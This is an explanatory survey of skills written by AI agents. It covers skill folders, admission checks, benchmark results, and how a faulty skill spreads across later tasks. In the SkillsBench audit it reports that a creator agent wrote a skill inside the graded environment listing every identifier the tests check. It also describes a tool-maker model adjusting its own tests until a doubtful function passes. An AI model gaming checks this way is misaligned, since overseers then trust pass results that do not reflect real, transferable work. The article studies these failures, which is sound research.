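# Verifying skills and tools written by AI agents

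## What are agent-written skills, and what does checking one mean?

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software, for example by opening files, running commands, filling in web pages or writing programs. Once an agent has worked out how to do something, it can write down the procedure and save it for itself or another agent to use on similar tasks. A saved procedure for a class of tasks is called a skill, and the collection agents retrieve skills from is called a skill library. People write skills too, so researchers distinguish self-generated skills, which an agent wrote, from curated ones, which people wrote or vetted.

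*SoK*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times but still starts the next fix from nothing, because it loses what it learned when each conversation ends. A saved skill preserves the lesson along with any error in it, and the error then returns on every task for which an agent loads the skill.

### One skill folder

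Several agent products share a file format named Agent Skills. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder with one compulsory file, SKILL.md, and whatever else the author wants to add. A skill for handling PDF documents might look like this:

```
pdf-processing/
  SKILL.md                         name, description, instructions
  scripts/extract.py               a program the agent can run
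  references/pdf-spec-summary.md   background the agent can read
```

SKILL.md opens with a short block of metadata, which must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The sample description for the PDF skill, for example, ends with "Use when handling PDFs." The instructions follow the metadata in ordinary text, and the format places no restrictions on them.

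A skill becomes usable only through a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and files and runs its actions (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *SkillsBench*). Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent* describes the usual sequence. When a session starts, the harness searches certain directories for folders that contain a SKILL.md file and puts each skill's name and description into the model's prompt. This catalogue takes up 50 to 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. In most products, the model then decides from the catalogue alone whether a skill fits the task. If one does, the model reads all of SKILL.md, and it opens the scripts and reference files only when the instructions refer to them.

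Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) uses a PDF skill as an example. Anthropic's model, Claude, reads SKILL.md, then a separate file about filling in forms, and can run a Python script that lists a document's form fields without having to load the script or the PDF into its context.

Two details of this arrangement matter for checking. First, the agent selects skills by their descriptions, so a skill with sound instructions and a careless description may never be loaded, or may be loaded for the wrong task. Second, instructions tend to stay in the conversation once loaded. Agent Skills advises developers to exempt skill text from the trimming that shortens long conversations, and to let the model read a skill's files without asking the user each time. This is sensible when the skill is good, but it also means that a wrong instruction stays in effect until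 the session ends.

An agent can write such a folder as easily as a person can. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, may offer to save its approach as a skill after it solves a complex problem. The template in Nous Research's *Skills System* has headings for when to use the skill, the procedure, known pitfalls and "Verification", where the skill's author explains how to confirm that a task has worked. This check is useful, but it is part of the skill, so an author who got the procedure wrong may have got the check wrong too.

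### Code, prose and packages that hold both

Jiang and colleagues define a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, which returns 1 if the skill fits the agent's observations and goal, and 0 if it does not. The policy π is the skill's procedure, which maps observations and the history so far to the next action. T is the stopping condition, and R is the interface, meaning the skill's name, inputs and outputs. In a SKILL.md folder, the description largely determines when the skill applies (C), and the body and scripts supply the procedure (π).

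The definition doesn't specify what π consists of, and the way to check π depends largely on that. If π is a code function, a tester can call it with known inputs and compare the output with the right answer. For example, if extract.py is given a form with twelve fields, it should list all twelve. The same inputs will give the same result later, as long as the libraries and file formats the function depends on have not changed.

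If π is written instructions, there is no code to execute. A model has to interpret the instructions and act on them, and a different model may act differently. Jiang and colleagues conclude that traditional testing cannot verify such skills. A reviewer can catch outright mistakes by reading the text, but has to observe what agents do with the instructions to learn whether they work. In the Agent Skills evaluation guide, skill authors therefore run tasks with the skill and against a baseline, and write assertions, which are checkable statements about what the output should contain. Each run tests the skill together with one model and one harness.

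Most SKILL.md folders with scripts are mixed packages, which have a weakness of their own because the instructions and the code can conflict. The agent then has to choose which to follow. Tests of the script don't detect this conflict. They also don't check the sentence that tells the agent when to run the script, which can be wrong even if all the code is correct.

The terms "tool" and "skill" overlap. A tool is a function or program that an agent can call, and normally someone else supplies it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, distinguishes the two by role. The same Python function is a tool if it comes from outside and a skill if the agent proposed it, revises it and keeps it in a library. On this view, an agent-written tool is an executable skill. Li finds that the word "skill" is used for six different things, including small sets of trained model weights, which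 testers cannot read line by line and can only probe through behaviour.

### Where the practice came from

The early systems stored code. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had the language model GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing short programs, with names such as craftStoneShovel. In each round, the system ran the program in the game and gave GPT-4 any error messages and feedback from the game, for instance that the player needed two more planks. It then used a second instance of GPT-4 to check whether the task was complete. If it was judged complete, the system added the program to a library, indexed by a numerical representation of the program's description. For each new task, the system retrieved the five closest matches from the library. If a task failed after four rounds, the system moved on to another.

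In the same month, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (LATM) to reasoning problems such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone. An expensive model wrote a Python function from three worked examples, tested it on three more, and packaged it with sample calls. A cheaper model could then use the function on every later problem of that type, so the expensive model had to be paid for only once.

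The written and mixed forms got a common format later, when Anthropic introduced SKILL.md folders in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. Anthropic's engineers already hoped that agents would eventually "create, edit, and evaluate Skills on their own". Public collections grew quickly, and so did research. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, two date from 2023 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

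### From one task to the library

Suppose an agent is filling in a supplier's registration form. It enters the date month first, and the form rejects it. It tries again day first, and the form accepts it. The record of what the agent did and observed is called a trajectory, and the agent can draw a skill from it. Here it proposes, "When filling in PDF forms, enter dates day first."

The next step is admission, in which a verifier (a test, program, model or person) decides whether the candidate enters the library. The check the candidate must pass is called the admission gate. If it passes, the harness stores the folder. Weeks later, an agent completing an American tax form sees the description, retrieves the skill and uses it to write 4 March as 04/03, which the form accepts as April 3. Somebody may eventually notice the error, and the skill then needs repair (a narrower rule) or removal.

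Write L(t) for the library after t updates, s for a candidate skill, and V(s) for the verifier's verdict, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. In the simplest case, where the only possible change is an addition:

L(t+1) = L(t) ∪ {s} if V(s) = 1

L(t+1) = L(t) if V(s) = 0

Li gives a more general version, in which an update starts from a trigger (the end of a task, a failure, a timer) and a learning signal (a reward, a critique), and may refine, merge or prune skills as well as add them. In both versions, the agent that works on the next task draws on the updated library, L(t+1). It usually has no access to the trajectories behind the skills and no reason to recheck them, so the verifier, V, determines which skills are available for later tasks. If V accepts everything, the library becomes what Li calls "an unfiltered append-only store".

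If V rejects a good skill, the agent has to work out the procedure again. A false acceptance, where V accepts a faulty skill, leaves the fault in L(t+1), L(t+2) and so on until someone removes it. In the meantime, agents use the skill on tasks and may write further skills from the resulting trajectories.

Hermes shows how the later stages look in a working product. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, the software counts how often the agent views, uses and patches each managed skill, marks skills as stale after long disuse, and later moves them to an archive from which the user can restore them. A ledger records each change and whether the user, the agent or the maintenance process made it, and the user can undo a single edit. The user can also require approval before the agent writes to the library, but has to turn that setting on. Because automatic archiving is based on disuse, the day-first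 skill would never go stale if agents kept loading it, and the agent or its user would have to notice the wrong dates and correct the skill.

### Four questions inside "verified"

Someone who calls the day-first skill verified could mean any of four things, and could be right about one while wrong about the rest.

Whether a skill runs is the easiest thing to establish, though people can mistake passing validation for running. The Agent Skills validation command checks that the metadata is well formed and that the name follows the rules, so a skill with nonsensical instructions can pass. Testing whether a skill runs requires executing its script, or having an agent follow its steps, and seeing that nothing breaks, a test the day-first skill passes.

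A skill's content is correct if the procedure does what the description states, across the whole class of tasks that the description covers. For some skills, an author can write this as a contract that states when the skill applies and what must be true after it has run. But tests sample only some of the cases, and Li cautions that passing one contract does not prove that a skill will transfer widely. In the notation above, the date rule's π was right for the form that produced it, but its C was too broad, which is an easy mistake for an author with only one trajectory to go on.

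Checking whether a skill improves results means comparing the same tasks done with and without it. A correct skill can fail this test, because the model may already have had the information in it, and reading the skill takes extra time and tokens. Agent Skills recommends recording both time and tokens, since a skill that improves the output but triples token use is a different trade-off from one that improves the output and uses fewer tokens. An incorrect skill can also pass. A skill with nine good rules and a wrong date rule may well raise the average, so a favourable comparison is weak evidence that every line is right.

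Checking a skill includes asking whether it is safe in the situation where an agent reuses it. For example, a form-filling skill might end by saving over the original file. This did no harm when the agent that wrote the skill was working on a copy, but the next user's file is the only signed version of a contract. The script runs, matches its description and saves effort on most days, but here it overwrites the signed contract. Inspecting the skill alone could not have shown whether this reuse was safe, because the harm depends on the file, the permissions and what the user wanted.

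### When to check, and who should do it

Li sorts verifiers by whether they act when a skill is written, when it is reused, or during periodic maintenance. Voyager and LATM both check at writing, when the trajectory is still available and a rejected skill has done no damage, but future tasks are unknown. A check at reuse can take account of the actual file and permissions, so it could stop the overwriting of the signed contract, but it adds some delay to every task. Periodic checks are for skills that once worked but stop working when a website's layout or a program's interface changes, even though the procedure is still valid in form. Some systems combine these checks by admitting a skill on trial, then promoting it, quarantining it or rolling it back as evidence comes in.

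The agent that wrote a skill is usually the easiest checker to use, and it may well catch its own slips, such as a misspelt file name. But it is poor at catching its own mistaken assumptions. If an agent wrongly assumes that all forms require dates with the day first, it will write that rule into both the skill and the test's expected answer, so the test will pass.

Both of the 2023 systems run some of this risk. In Voyager, the critic is a separate instance of GPT-4, so it probably shares the misconceptions of the instance that wrote the program. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the critic the state of the game, including an inventory that shows whether the player has a stone shovel, regardless of what GPT-4 believes. In LATM, the model that wrote the function also writes the tests, though the problems in them come from an existing dataset. When a test fails, Cai and colleagues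 have the model correct only the function call inside the test. If the failures continue past a set limit, the system gives up on the tool. The corrected calls are useful as examples for the cheaper model, but the procedure lets the model that wrote the function adjust the tests until a doubtful function passes on three cases.

Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes partial remedies in its tool for skill authors. The tool runs each test with a separate agent in a clean context, so nothing carries over between runs. Other agents then compare the outputs of two versions without knowing which is which, which removes any preference for the newer version. However, blind comparison can't supply a fact that the model lacks. If neither the author nor the judge knows that a tax form requires the month first, a date written as 04/03 with the day first will look right to both.

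## How good are the skills agents write without a check?

SkillsBench is the most direct test of unchecked skills. Li and colleagues use its 87 tasks to compare agents with no skills, agents with curated skills and agents with skills written by an agent. The tasks cover eight domains and include estimating flood risk from river data, building a pivot table in Excel and scheduling machines in a factory. Reviewers rejected nearly four in five of the 400 candidate tasks that contributors submitted.

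Each task comes with written instructions, a reference solution and a test script. The script checks the agent's output against fixed assertions, and the agent passes only if every assertion holds. No model judges the answers. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each pairing one model with one harness. The agent in each configuration attempted every task three times without skills and three times with the curated ones, for 9,396 runs in all.

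Curated skills raised the mean pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every configuration improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 points for GLM 5.1. On the flood-risk task, agents without a skill improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With the curated skill, which named the probability distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and gave the function calls to fit it, they passed 68.5% of the time.

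These skills are unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on the benchmark's quality scale, against 6.2 for public skills. Reviewers also looked for tasks on which a skill would make a clear difference. The average public skill would probably add less. Even so, agents did worse with the curated skill on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. In some of those cases, the skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.

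### One agent writes, another solves

To find out whether agents can supply such skills themselves, Li and colleagues split the work between two sessions. In the creator session, an agent receives the task without its curated skills, along with Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing skills. The agent is told to read the task, inspect the environment as far as necessary and write one or more skill folders, but not to solve the task. In the solver session, a fresh agent receives the same task and those folders, but none of the creator's reasoning. The skills are not checked between sessions, so the solver gets whatever the creator wrote.

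The experiment used three coding agents, each running its own company's model. The table shows pass rates in per cent, with the change from running without skills in brackets.

| Skills available | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 46.8 | 36.0 |
| Self-generated | 34.9 (−8.1) | 35.5 (−11.3) | 24.5 (−11.5) |
| Curated | 61.2 (+18.2) | 66.5 (+19.7) | 60.8 (+24.8) |

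All three did worse with self-generated skills than with none. (The first version of SkillsBench, from February 2026, had put the average loss at 1.3 points.)

Each agent is missing between three and eight of its 261 runs with self-generated skills. Even if all the missing runs had passed, all three agents would still have scored lower than they did without skills. Li and colleagues also note that Claude Code ran at "max" effort with self-generated skills but at "high" without skills. More effort would normally help, so this probably didn't cause the loss, but it makes the −8.1 comparison less exact than the other two, where the settings matched.

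Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, has since run many newer models on SkillsBench, and curated skills still help. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, gained 21.0 points. But Vals AI tested the models only without skills and with curated ones, so its results don't show whether newer models also write better skills.

### What the solvers did with the skills

Li and colleagues then read 12 solver trajectories to find out why the self-generated skills did badly. They chose tasks on which the conditions differed sharply, so the audit can reveal causes but not how common each one is.

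The solver often never opened the generated skill. In 10 of the 12 audited Codex and Gemini CLI trajectories, there is no sign that the agent listed, read or mentioned the generated folders. The Gemini logs leave out tool outputs, so for those runs the auditors inferred this from the agent's behaviour. The harnesses present curated skills to the agent through their usual catalogue, and the generated ones evidently didn't reach it in the same way. Skills that the agent never read can't have misled it, so their contents didn't cause some of the drop in the table, and the audit doesn't fully explain what did.

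In the Claude Code runs, the creator and solver worked one after the other within a single trial, and writing the skill could prevent the task from being completed. One task was to export a 3D scene to OBJ, a standard file format. The creator produced a correct export and checked it, but saved it in a temporary folder because its instructions forbade it to solve the task. The log ends before the creator had finished writing SKILL.md, and the trial never produced the required file. Claude Code passes this task both with the curated skill and with no skill.

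The audit's best result for a self-generated skill was also misleading. On a task to fix a web app whose layout jumps around, Claude Code passed every time with the generated skill and failed every time with the curated one. But the creator had written the generated skill inside the environment that the tests would later grade. That skill lists the faulty components, every identifier the tests check for and the order in which to make the fixes. It would be no use on another app, whereas the curated skill contains the general guidance and measuring tools that a reusable skill should have.

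Some solvers used a generated skill and inherited its mistakes. For a task on reading vital signs from radar, the curated skill has the agent run several checks, including a second method of analysing the signal. The generated skill uses a single script instead. The script tested whether its output was plausible, but its limits were so loose that it accepted an implausible result.

### The wrong unit in 3d-scan-calc

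The clearest case of an inherited mistake comes from the task 3d-scan-calc, in which the agent calculates an object's mass from a 3D scan. The scan is an STL file, which stores coordinates without units.

The creator assumed that the numbers were millimetres. It put this into SKILL.md as a "critical gotcha" and wrote a script with a fixed 1,000-fold conversion. In both trials that Li and colleagues describe, the solver read the skill, ran the script and submitted the result without questioning the unit. Every other step was right, but the mass was wrong by a factor of 1,000.

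As an invented example, suppose the coordinates are in centimetres, the object's volume is 250 cubic centimetres, and the material weighs 2 grams per cubic centimetre. The mass is then 500 grams. An agent that mistakes the volume for 250 cubic millimetres will divide by 1,000 to convert it to cubic centimetres, correctly multiply by the density, and get half a gram.

The curated skill for the task gives the opposite warning, "Do not assume millimeters", and adds that no conversion is needed. An agent with no skill would have had to choose a unit itself and might have looked for evidence. The solver could not tell that the creator had guessed, because the instruction sounded as if it came from experience and the script ran without errors.

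Ten days after these runs, the maintainers changed the grader to also accept the millimetre reading, and Li and colleagues warn that some of the zeros in their audit come from the grading. The task evidently allowed both readings, so this is a weaker example of a wrong answer than it first appears. But the solver treated a debatable assumption as fact and built its whole answer on it, and it would have done the same if the assumption had been plainly false.

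### When agents do read their own skills

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) came close to testing whether skills that agents write help once the agents are made to open them. Its exercises covered investment management tasks such as building a portfolio, estimating losses in a market crash or extracting figures from company filings. Agents worked with no skills, with a curated package, or with instructions to write one to three skill documents, load them and then answer. The writing and solving took place in one session of at most 12 turns. Programs scored the answers from 0 to 1 against hidden solutions.

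The agents loaded their own skills in 97.7% of these sessions and gained almost nothing. Across eight models, the mean score was 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-generated skills and 0.528 with curated ones. The 95% confidence interval for the self-generated gain runs from −0.002 to +0.011, which is compatible with no effect at all. Writing the skills also doubled the median token use, from about 20,000 to 40,000 per exercise. (A ninth model, Phi-4, ran out of turns on every exercise, and Bek and colleagues left it out of these averages.)

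The average combines results that differed by model and task. Four models scored higher with their own skills and four scored lower. GPT-4.1 rose from 0.330 to 0.398, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.534 to 0.488. On risk-management exercises the gain was 0.034, small but clearly above zero, and agents got noticeably better at checking whether a portfolio kept to a client's limits.

The comparison with curated skills is also unfair to self-generated skills, because the curated package contained tested programs as well as documents. A follow-up paper, *Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), tested the two parts separately. On a 100-point scale, the documents alone added 5.6 points and the programs alone added 19.5. The self-generated skills were documents, so their 0.5 points should be compared with the 5.6 points that human-written documents added. The human-written documents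 still helped more, but most of the curated package's advantage came from its programs.

### Tasks on which agent-written skills helped

Agents do much better in an experiment by Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*. It has 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench, and 100 versions of those tasks with different data or wording. A model writes skills from the task's instructions and one version, and a fixed agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then uses them on every version. Six models took turns as the writer, using four methods:

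- writing the skill in one pass;
- writing it, attempting the task and revising the skill once;
- revising it with hints from a teacher model that can see the human-written skill;
- following a structured process based on Anthropic's skill-creator.

Without skills, the agent passed 10.2% of the time. With generated skills, the four methods averaged between 27.3% and 31.1%, and every combination of model and method beat the no-skill result. With human-written skills, the agent passed 74.5% of the time. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing in one pass, closed about 45% of the gap between no skills and human-written ones. The agent also used fewer tokens with generated skills, averaging 390,000 to 528,000 depending on the method, compared with 727,000 without skills. These figures exclude the tokens used to write the skills.

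With these skills, the agent did about as well on versions of a task that the writer had never seen as on the one it had, so the skills weren't just stored answers. But most skills worked on some versions of a task and failed on others, which suggests that they captured part of the procedure.

The choice of tasks explains some of this success. Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent failed at least half the time without a skill and that an agent could solve with a human-written one. If an agent already fails nine times in ten, a bad skill can lower its pass rate only slightly. The pass rate had a little more room to fall on the two tasks in the "utilities" category, organising files and simulating temperatures. The agent passed these 16.7% of the time with no skill, and all four methods lowered that, one of them to 4.2%.

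Almost all the generated skills contained only instructions. A third of the human-written skills included scripts, compared with at most about 1% of those from any of the four methods. If code matters as much elsewhere as it did in the finance exercises, the lack of scripts could explain part of the remaining gap.

A single round of revision without outside help raised the average only from 30.4% to 31.1%. In a side experiment, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 revise its skills over four rounds on office tasks such as filling in court forms. When the model could learn only from its own runs, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. With the teacher's hints, it rose steadily. They conclude that outside feedback improves a skill, while self-revision makes it drift. This is plausible, but they tested only one model on one category of tasks. In the main experiment,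 skills written with a teacher's help averaged only 27.5%, partly because the agent used them least. Few agents will have a teacher that has already read the right procedure.

In ordinary use, an agent may have no teacher or test. For example, Hermes by default edits skills without testing the result, according to *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026).

### Practice, feedback and new tasks

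A skill should help on tasks its author hasn't seen, after the author has had some practice. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 180 tasks in 30 families of six. Each family is built around one procedure, such as resolving conflicts between two versions of a program or fetching every page of results from a web service. An agent first attempts three tasks from a family. After an attempt, a separate model call receives a summary of the trajectory and the verifier's feedback, and can write a skill, revise one or leave the skill library unchanged.

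Lei and colleagues then freeze the library and give the agent three harder tasks from the family. One hides the need for the skill inside a broader request, one offers a shortcut that would satisfy a shallow check, and one requires combining the skill with others.

Agents did not reliably write useful skills even with practice and feedback. Across ten models, agents that revised their skills only after failures scored an average of 2.56 percentage points lower on new tasks than agents without skills, and eight of the ten models did worse. Agents that updated their skills after every attempt gained 0.44 points on average, which is less than one extra task per model out of 90. Five models did better and three did worse. Skills written from a description of the task family, before any attempt, also lowered the average by 2.56 points, although Gemini 3 Flash gained 4.4 points.

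Testing these skills only on the tasks that produced them would have made them look helpful. When Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its practice tasks with the skills it had written from experience, its success rate was 10.0 percentage points higher than without skills. On the new tasks, its success rate was 5.6 points lower with the skills than without them.

The agents' experience did contain something useful. When Lei and colleagues gave agents summaries of earlier attempts instead of skills, the agents solved 37.6% of the new tasks, about three points more than with neither. A model seems to lose much of the value when it condenses an attempt into a general procedure. Human help didn't guarantee good skills either. Skills that a model drafted and people refined lowered the average by 2.44 points when nobody revised them further, though Lei and colleagues had deliberately left gaps in them.

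Models can also write skills from existing material, without attempting any tasks. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, had six models write skills from code repositories and long documents, using five methods, and tested the skills on 187 tasks. They counted a task as solved if any of three tries passed. Agents without skills solved 13.8% of the repository tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks. With generated skills, the averages for the five methods ranged from 10.8% to 14.4% on repository tasks and from 21.4% to 25.0% on document tasks. Individual results have a margin of error of about five points either way, so most of these differences could be chance.

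The causes of failure differed with the source. On repository tasks, just over half of the failures came from missing dependencies or other problems running the code. On documents of specialist knowledge, Zhou and colleagues traced 44% to mishandled rules or states and 37% to wrong numbers or formulas. Many skills with these mistakes would run without an error message, as the script in 3d-scan-calc did.

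### Why the results differ

The table compares the designs. Changes are relative to agents without skills and are in percentage points, except for FinSkillBench, where they are in hundredths of the score.

| Benchmark | What the writer had | What the skill faced | Agent-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | the task, but no attempt at solving it | the same task, fresh agent | −11.5 to −8.1 | +18.2 to +24.8 |
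| FinSkillBench | the task, but no attempt at solving it | the same task, same session | +0.5 | +16.2 |
| SkillLearnBench | one version of the task, with feedback in some methods | that version and others | +17.2 to +20.9 | +64.3 |
| SkillEvolBench | up to three graded attempts | new, harder tasks | −2.6 to +0.4 | −2.4 (gaps left in) |
| SkillGenBench (Zhou and colleagues) | code or documents | tasks drawn from that source | −3.0 to +1.6 | none reported |

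Feedback alone doesn't explain the pattern. Writing skills in one pass, with no attempt and no feedback, gained 20 points in SkillLearnBench, while three graded attempts produced almost no gain in SkillEvolBench. How much the agent could already do seems to matter more. SkillLearnBench's agent started at 10%, while the three agents in SkillsBench's self-generated test started between 36% and 47%, so a bad skill could make them fail far more tasks they would otherwise have solved. The solvers also used about 71% of the one-pass skills in SkillLearnBench, whereas many solvers in the SkillsBench audit never found their skills. None of these experiments varies one factor at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

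Agents may still be able to write good skills. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a SkillsBench pass rate of 60.7% with skills that its method improved automatically over repeated rounds, compared with 56.4% with human-curated skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with ordinary self-generated skills. The improved skills are specific to each task, so the result is stronger evidence that they help with known tasks than that they transfer to new ones.

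Checking can make a large difference to such methods. The cleanest comparison in Li's survey comes from CoEvoSkills, a system that develops skills together with a stand-in for the real tests. Removing only the stand-in lowered the system's pass rate on SkillsBench from 71.1% to 41.1%.

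## How does one faulty skill cause later failures?

A faulty skill can repeat its mistake each time an agent loads it. It can also cause failures in other skills that call it, and agents may learn new skills from work it has influenced. Editing a skill doesn't always improve it, because a series of reasonable edits can make a sound skill faulty.

### The same fault on task after task

If agents use a faulty skill on n tasks before someone fixes or removes it, and the fault makes each task fail with probability f, the skill causes n × f failures on average. These tasks can be quite different from the one that produced the skill. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) studies agents that learn to operate desktop software. In a run of 35 rounds on the image editor GIMP, 43.3% of skill calls retrieved a skill that came from a different task. The log doesn't show whether the agent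 followed the skills it retrieved.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested how incorrect skills affect an agent's performance. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills with the same scope, one containing a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, then attempted 30 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. It solved 23% without skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the incorrect ones. The gap between 23% and 20% is a single task, so this is little evidence that incorrect skills were worse than no skills. The clearer loss was the 17-point improvement over no skills that correct ones would have provided.

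### SkillFlow's sequences of tasks

An experiment can show a fault returning only if the agent keeps its skills from one task to the next. In *SKILLFLOW*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 166 office tasks, grouped into 20 families of eight or nine. The tasks in a family share a workflow but differ in subject, files and difficulty. In one family, the agent has to calculate weighted risk scores in Excel for one kind of organisation after another, including hospitals and ports.

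The agent starts each family with an empty library and works through the tasks in order of difficulty. After each task, the model receives the trajectory and a written account of what the verifier found missing or wrong. It replies with a patch that can add, rewrite or delete skill files, and the agent takes the patched library into the next task. No admission gate checks the patch. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with this procedure and the percentage completed when the same tasks were run without skills.

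| Model | No skills | Evolving skills | Change | Skills per family | Tasks using a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7 | 71.1 | +8.4 | 1.05 | 46% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.3 | 34.9 | +6.6 | 2.5 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4 | 55.4 | +6.0 | 2.55 | 73% |
| GPT 5.4 | 33.1 | 36.8 | +3.6 | 1.05 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.4 | 60.8 | +2.4 | 1.5 | 61% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.4 | 56.0 | +0.6 | 1.5 | 67% |
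| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 2.55 | 53% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 37.4 | 36.8 | −0.6 | 4.6 | 51% |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 45.2 | 44.6 | −0.6 | 5.45 | 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 24.7 | 24.1 | −0.6 | 5.2 | 67% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 52.4 | 46.4 | −6.0 | 1.1 | 85% |

One task is worth 0.6 points, so four of these changes equal one task each. The changes at the ends of the table are larger. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 more tasks with its own skills, and GPT 5.3 Codex completed 10 fewer.

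From reading the trajectories, Zhao and colleagues conclude that once an incorrect skill is in the library, later tasks in the same family often inherit its flaw. They suggest that a model has difficulty abandoning its own reasoning. This fits the solvers in 3d-scan-calc, which accepted another session's guess about the unit. But they didn't count how often flaws were inherited or plant a known fault to see how far it would spread. We therefore can't say how many of the ten tasks GPT 5.3 Codex lost were due to inherited flaws.

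### Skills that call other skills

Under Jiang and colleagues' definition, a skill's policy can choose another skill as its next step. A skill for closing the month's accounts might call one that reconciles the bank account, which calls one that reads bank statements. If that last skill misreads a statement, the other two work from wrong figures, however good their own instructions are.

*SkillCraft* (2026) let agents nest skills up to ten levels deep and describes how one faulty skill broke the skills above it. A low-level skill for looking up an animal breed returned empty fields in unusual cases. The skill that called it crashed on the empty fields, and the top-level skill, which was compiling an encyclopedia of breeds, failed completely. A crash at least leaves an error message. If the lookup had instead returned a plausible but wrong weight, the top-level skill would have finished the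 encyclopedia with that weight in it.

Some invented figures show how quickly this adds up. Suppose that 60% of the skills an agent writes are sound, that a task needs five of them, and that any one faulty skill spoils the result. If the faults are independent of one another, the chance that all five skills are sound is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08, or 8%.

Now add an admission gate that accepts 95% of sound candidates and 20% of faulty ones. Out of 100 candidates, 60 are sound and 40 are faulty. The gate admits 57 of the sound ones and 8 of the faulty ones, so 57 of the library's 65 skills, or 88%, are sound. In general, if p is the share of candidates that are sound, a the share of sound candidates that the gate accepts, and b the share of faulty ones it accepts, then

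share of the library that is sound = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Five skills from this library are all sound 52% of the time, up from 8%, but nearly half of the tasks still use at least one faulty skill. The next table shows results for different gates.

| Sound candidates accepted | Faulty candidates accepted | Library sound | All five skills sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no gate) | 100% (no gate) | 60% | 8% |
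| 95% | 20% | 88% | 52% |
| 100% | 20% | 88% | 53% |
| 95% | 10% | 93% | 71% |
| 95% | 3% | 98% | 90% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from accepting fewer faulty candidates. Accepting every sound candidate gives agents more skills to use but barely changes the result. For nine in ten of these five-skill tasks to get only sound skills, the gate can accept no more than about 3% of the faulty candidates.

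### Shared mistakes and heavily used skills

Faults in skills written by the same model are related, but this arithmetic treats them as independent. If a model wrongly treats all 3D scans as being in millimetres in one skill, it will probably make the same mistake in every skill it writes for handling scans.

In the extreme case, the faulty 12% of the library all comes from one mistaken belief about one subject, and each task draws all five of its skills from a single subject. Then 88% of tasks get five sound skills and 12% get five faulty ones. The 88% is better than the 52% above because the faults are concentrated in fewer tasks. But every task on the affected subject fails, and comparing that subject's skills with one another won't reveal the problem, because they all share the same mistake.

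Gates can also miss the same faults. A second gate with the same error rates as the first, but independent mistakes, would cut the faulty skills admitted from 8 per 100 candidates to fewer than 2, and raise the chance that five admitted skills are all sound from 52% to 86%. A second gate that misses exactly the same faults as the first would remove none of them.

The damage from faulty skills also can't be estimated from their share alone, because it depends on how often agents call each skill. One faulty date-reading skill that 40% of tasks depend on can spoil 40% of a day's tasks, while twelve faulty skills that are each used in 1% of tasks can spoil at most 12%.

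*Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reconstructed the dependencies of 1.43 million public skills and found that reuse is concentrated in hubs and that skills build on other skills in chains. A skill can depend on a risky component that isn't named in it, so inspecting only the skill that the agent loads is not enough. The paper is about security, but ordinary bugs can spread through the same dependencies.

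SkillFlow reports a small-scale example of this. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3 Codex both produced about one skill per family of tasks. Zhao and colleagues generally favour such compact libraries because models that accumulated many narrow skills gained little. Yet one of these two models had the largest gain in the benchmark and the other had the largest loss. When a whole family of tasks relies on one skill, the results depend heavily on whether that skill is correct.

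### Learning from flawed work

An agent can also repeat a skill's mistake without loading the skill. For example, when the American tax form accepted the day-first skill's wrong date, the trajectory looked like a success. A model might later read that trajectory for lessons and write a new skill for entering dates day first on tax forms. Deleting the original skill would then leave both the new skill and the trajectory, from which a model could derive the same rule again.

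The best-known study of this kind of copying, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concerns stored examples rather than skills. It tested three agents, mostly on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent stored past tasks with its own answers, and before each new task it retrieved the most similar ones as examples.

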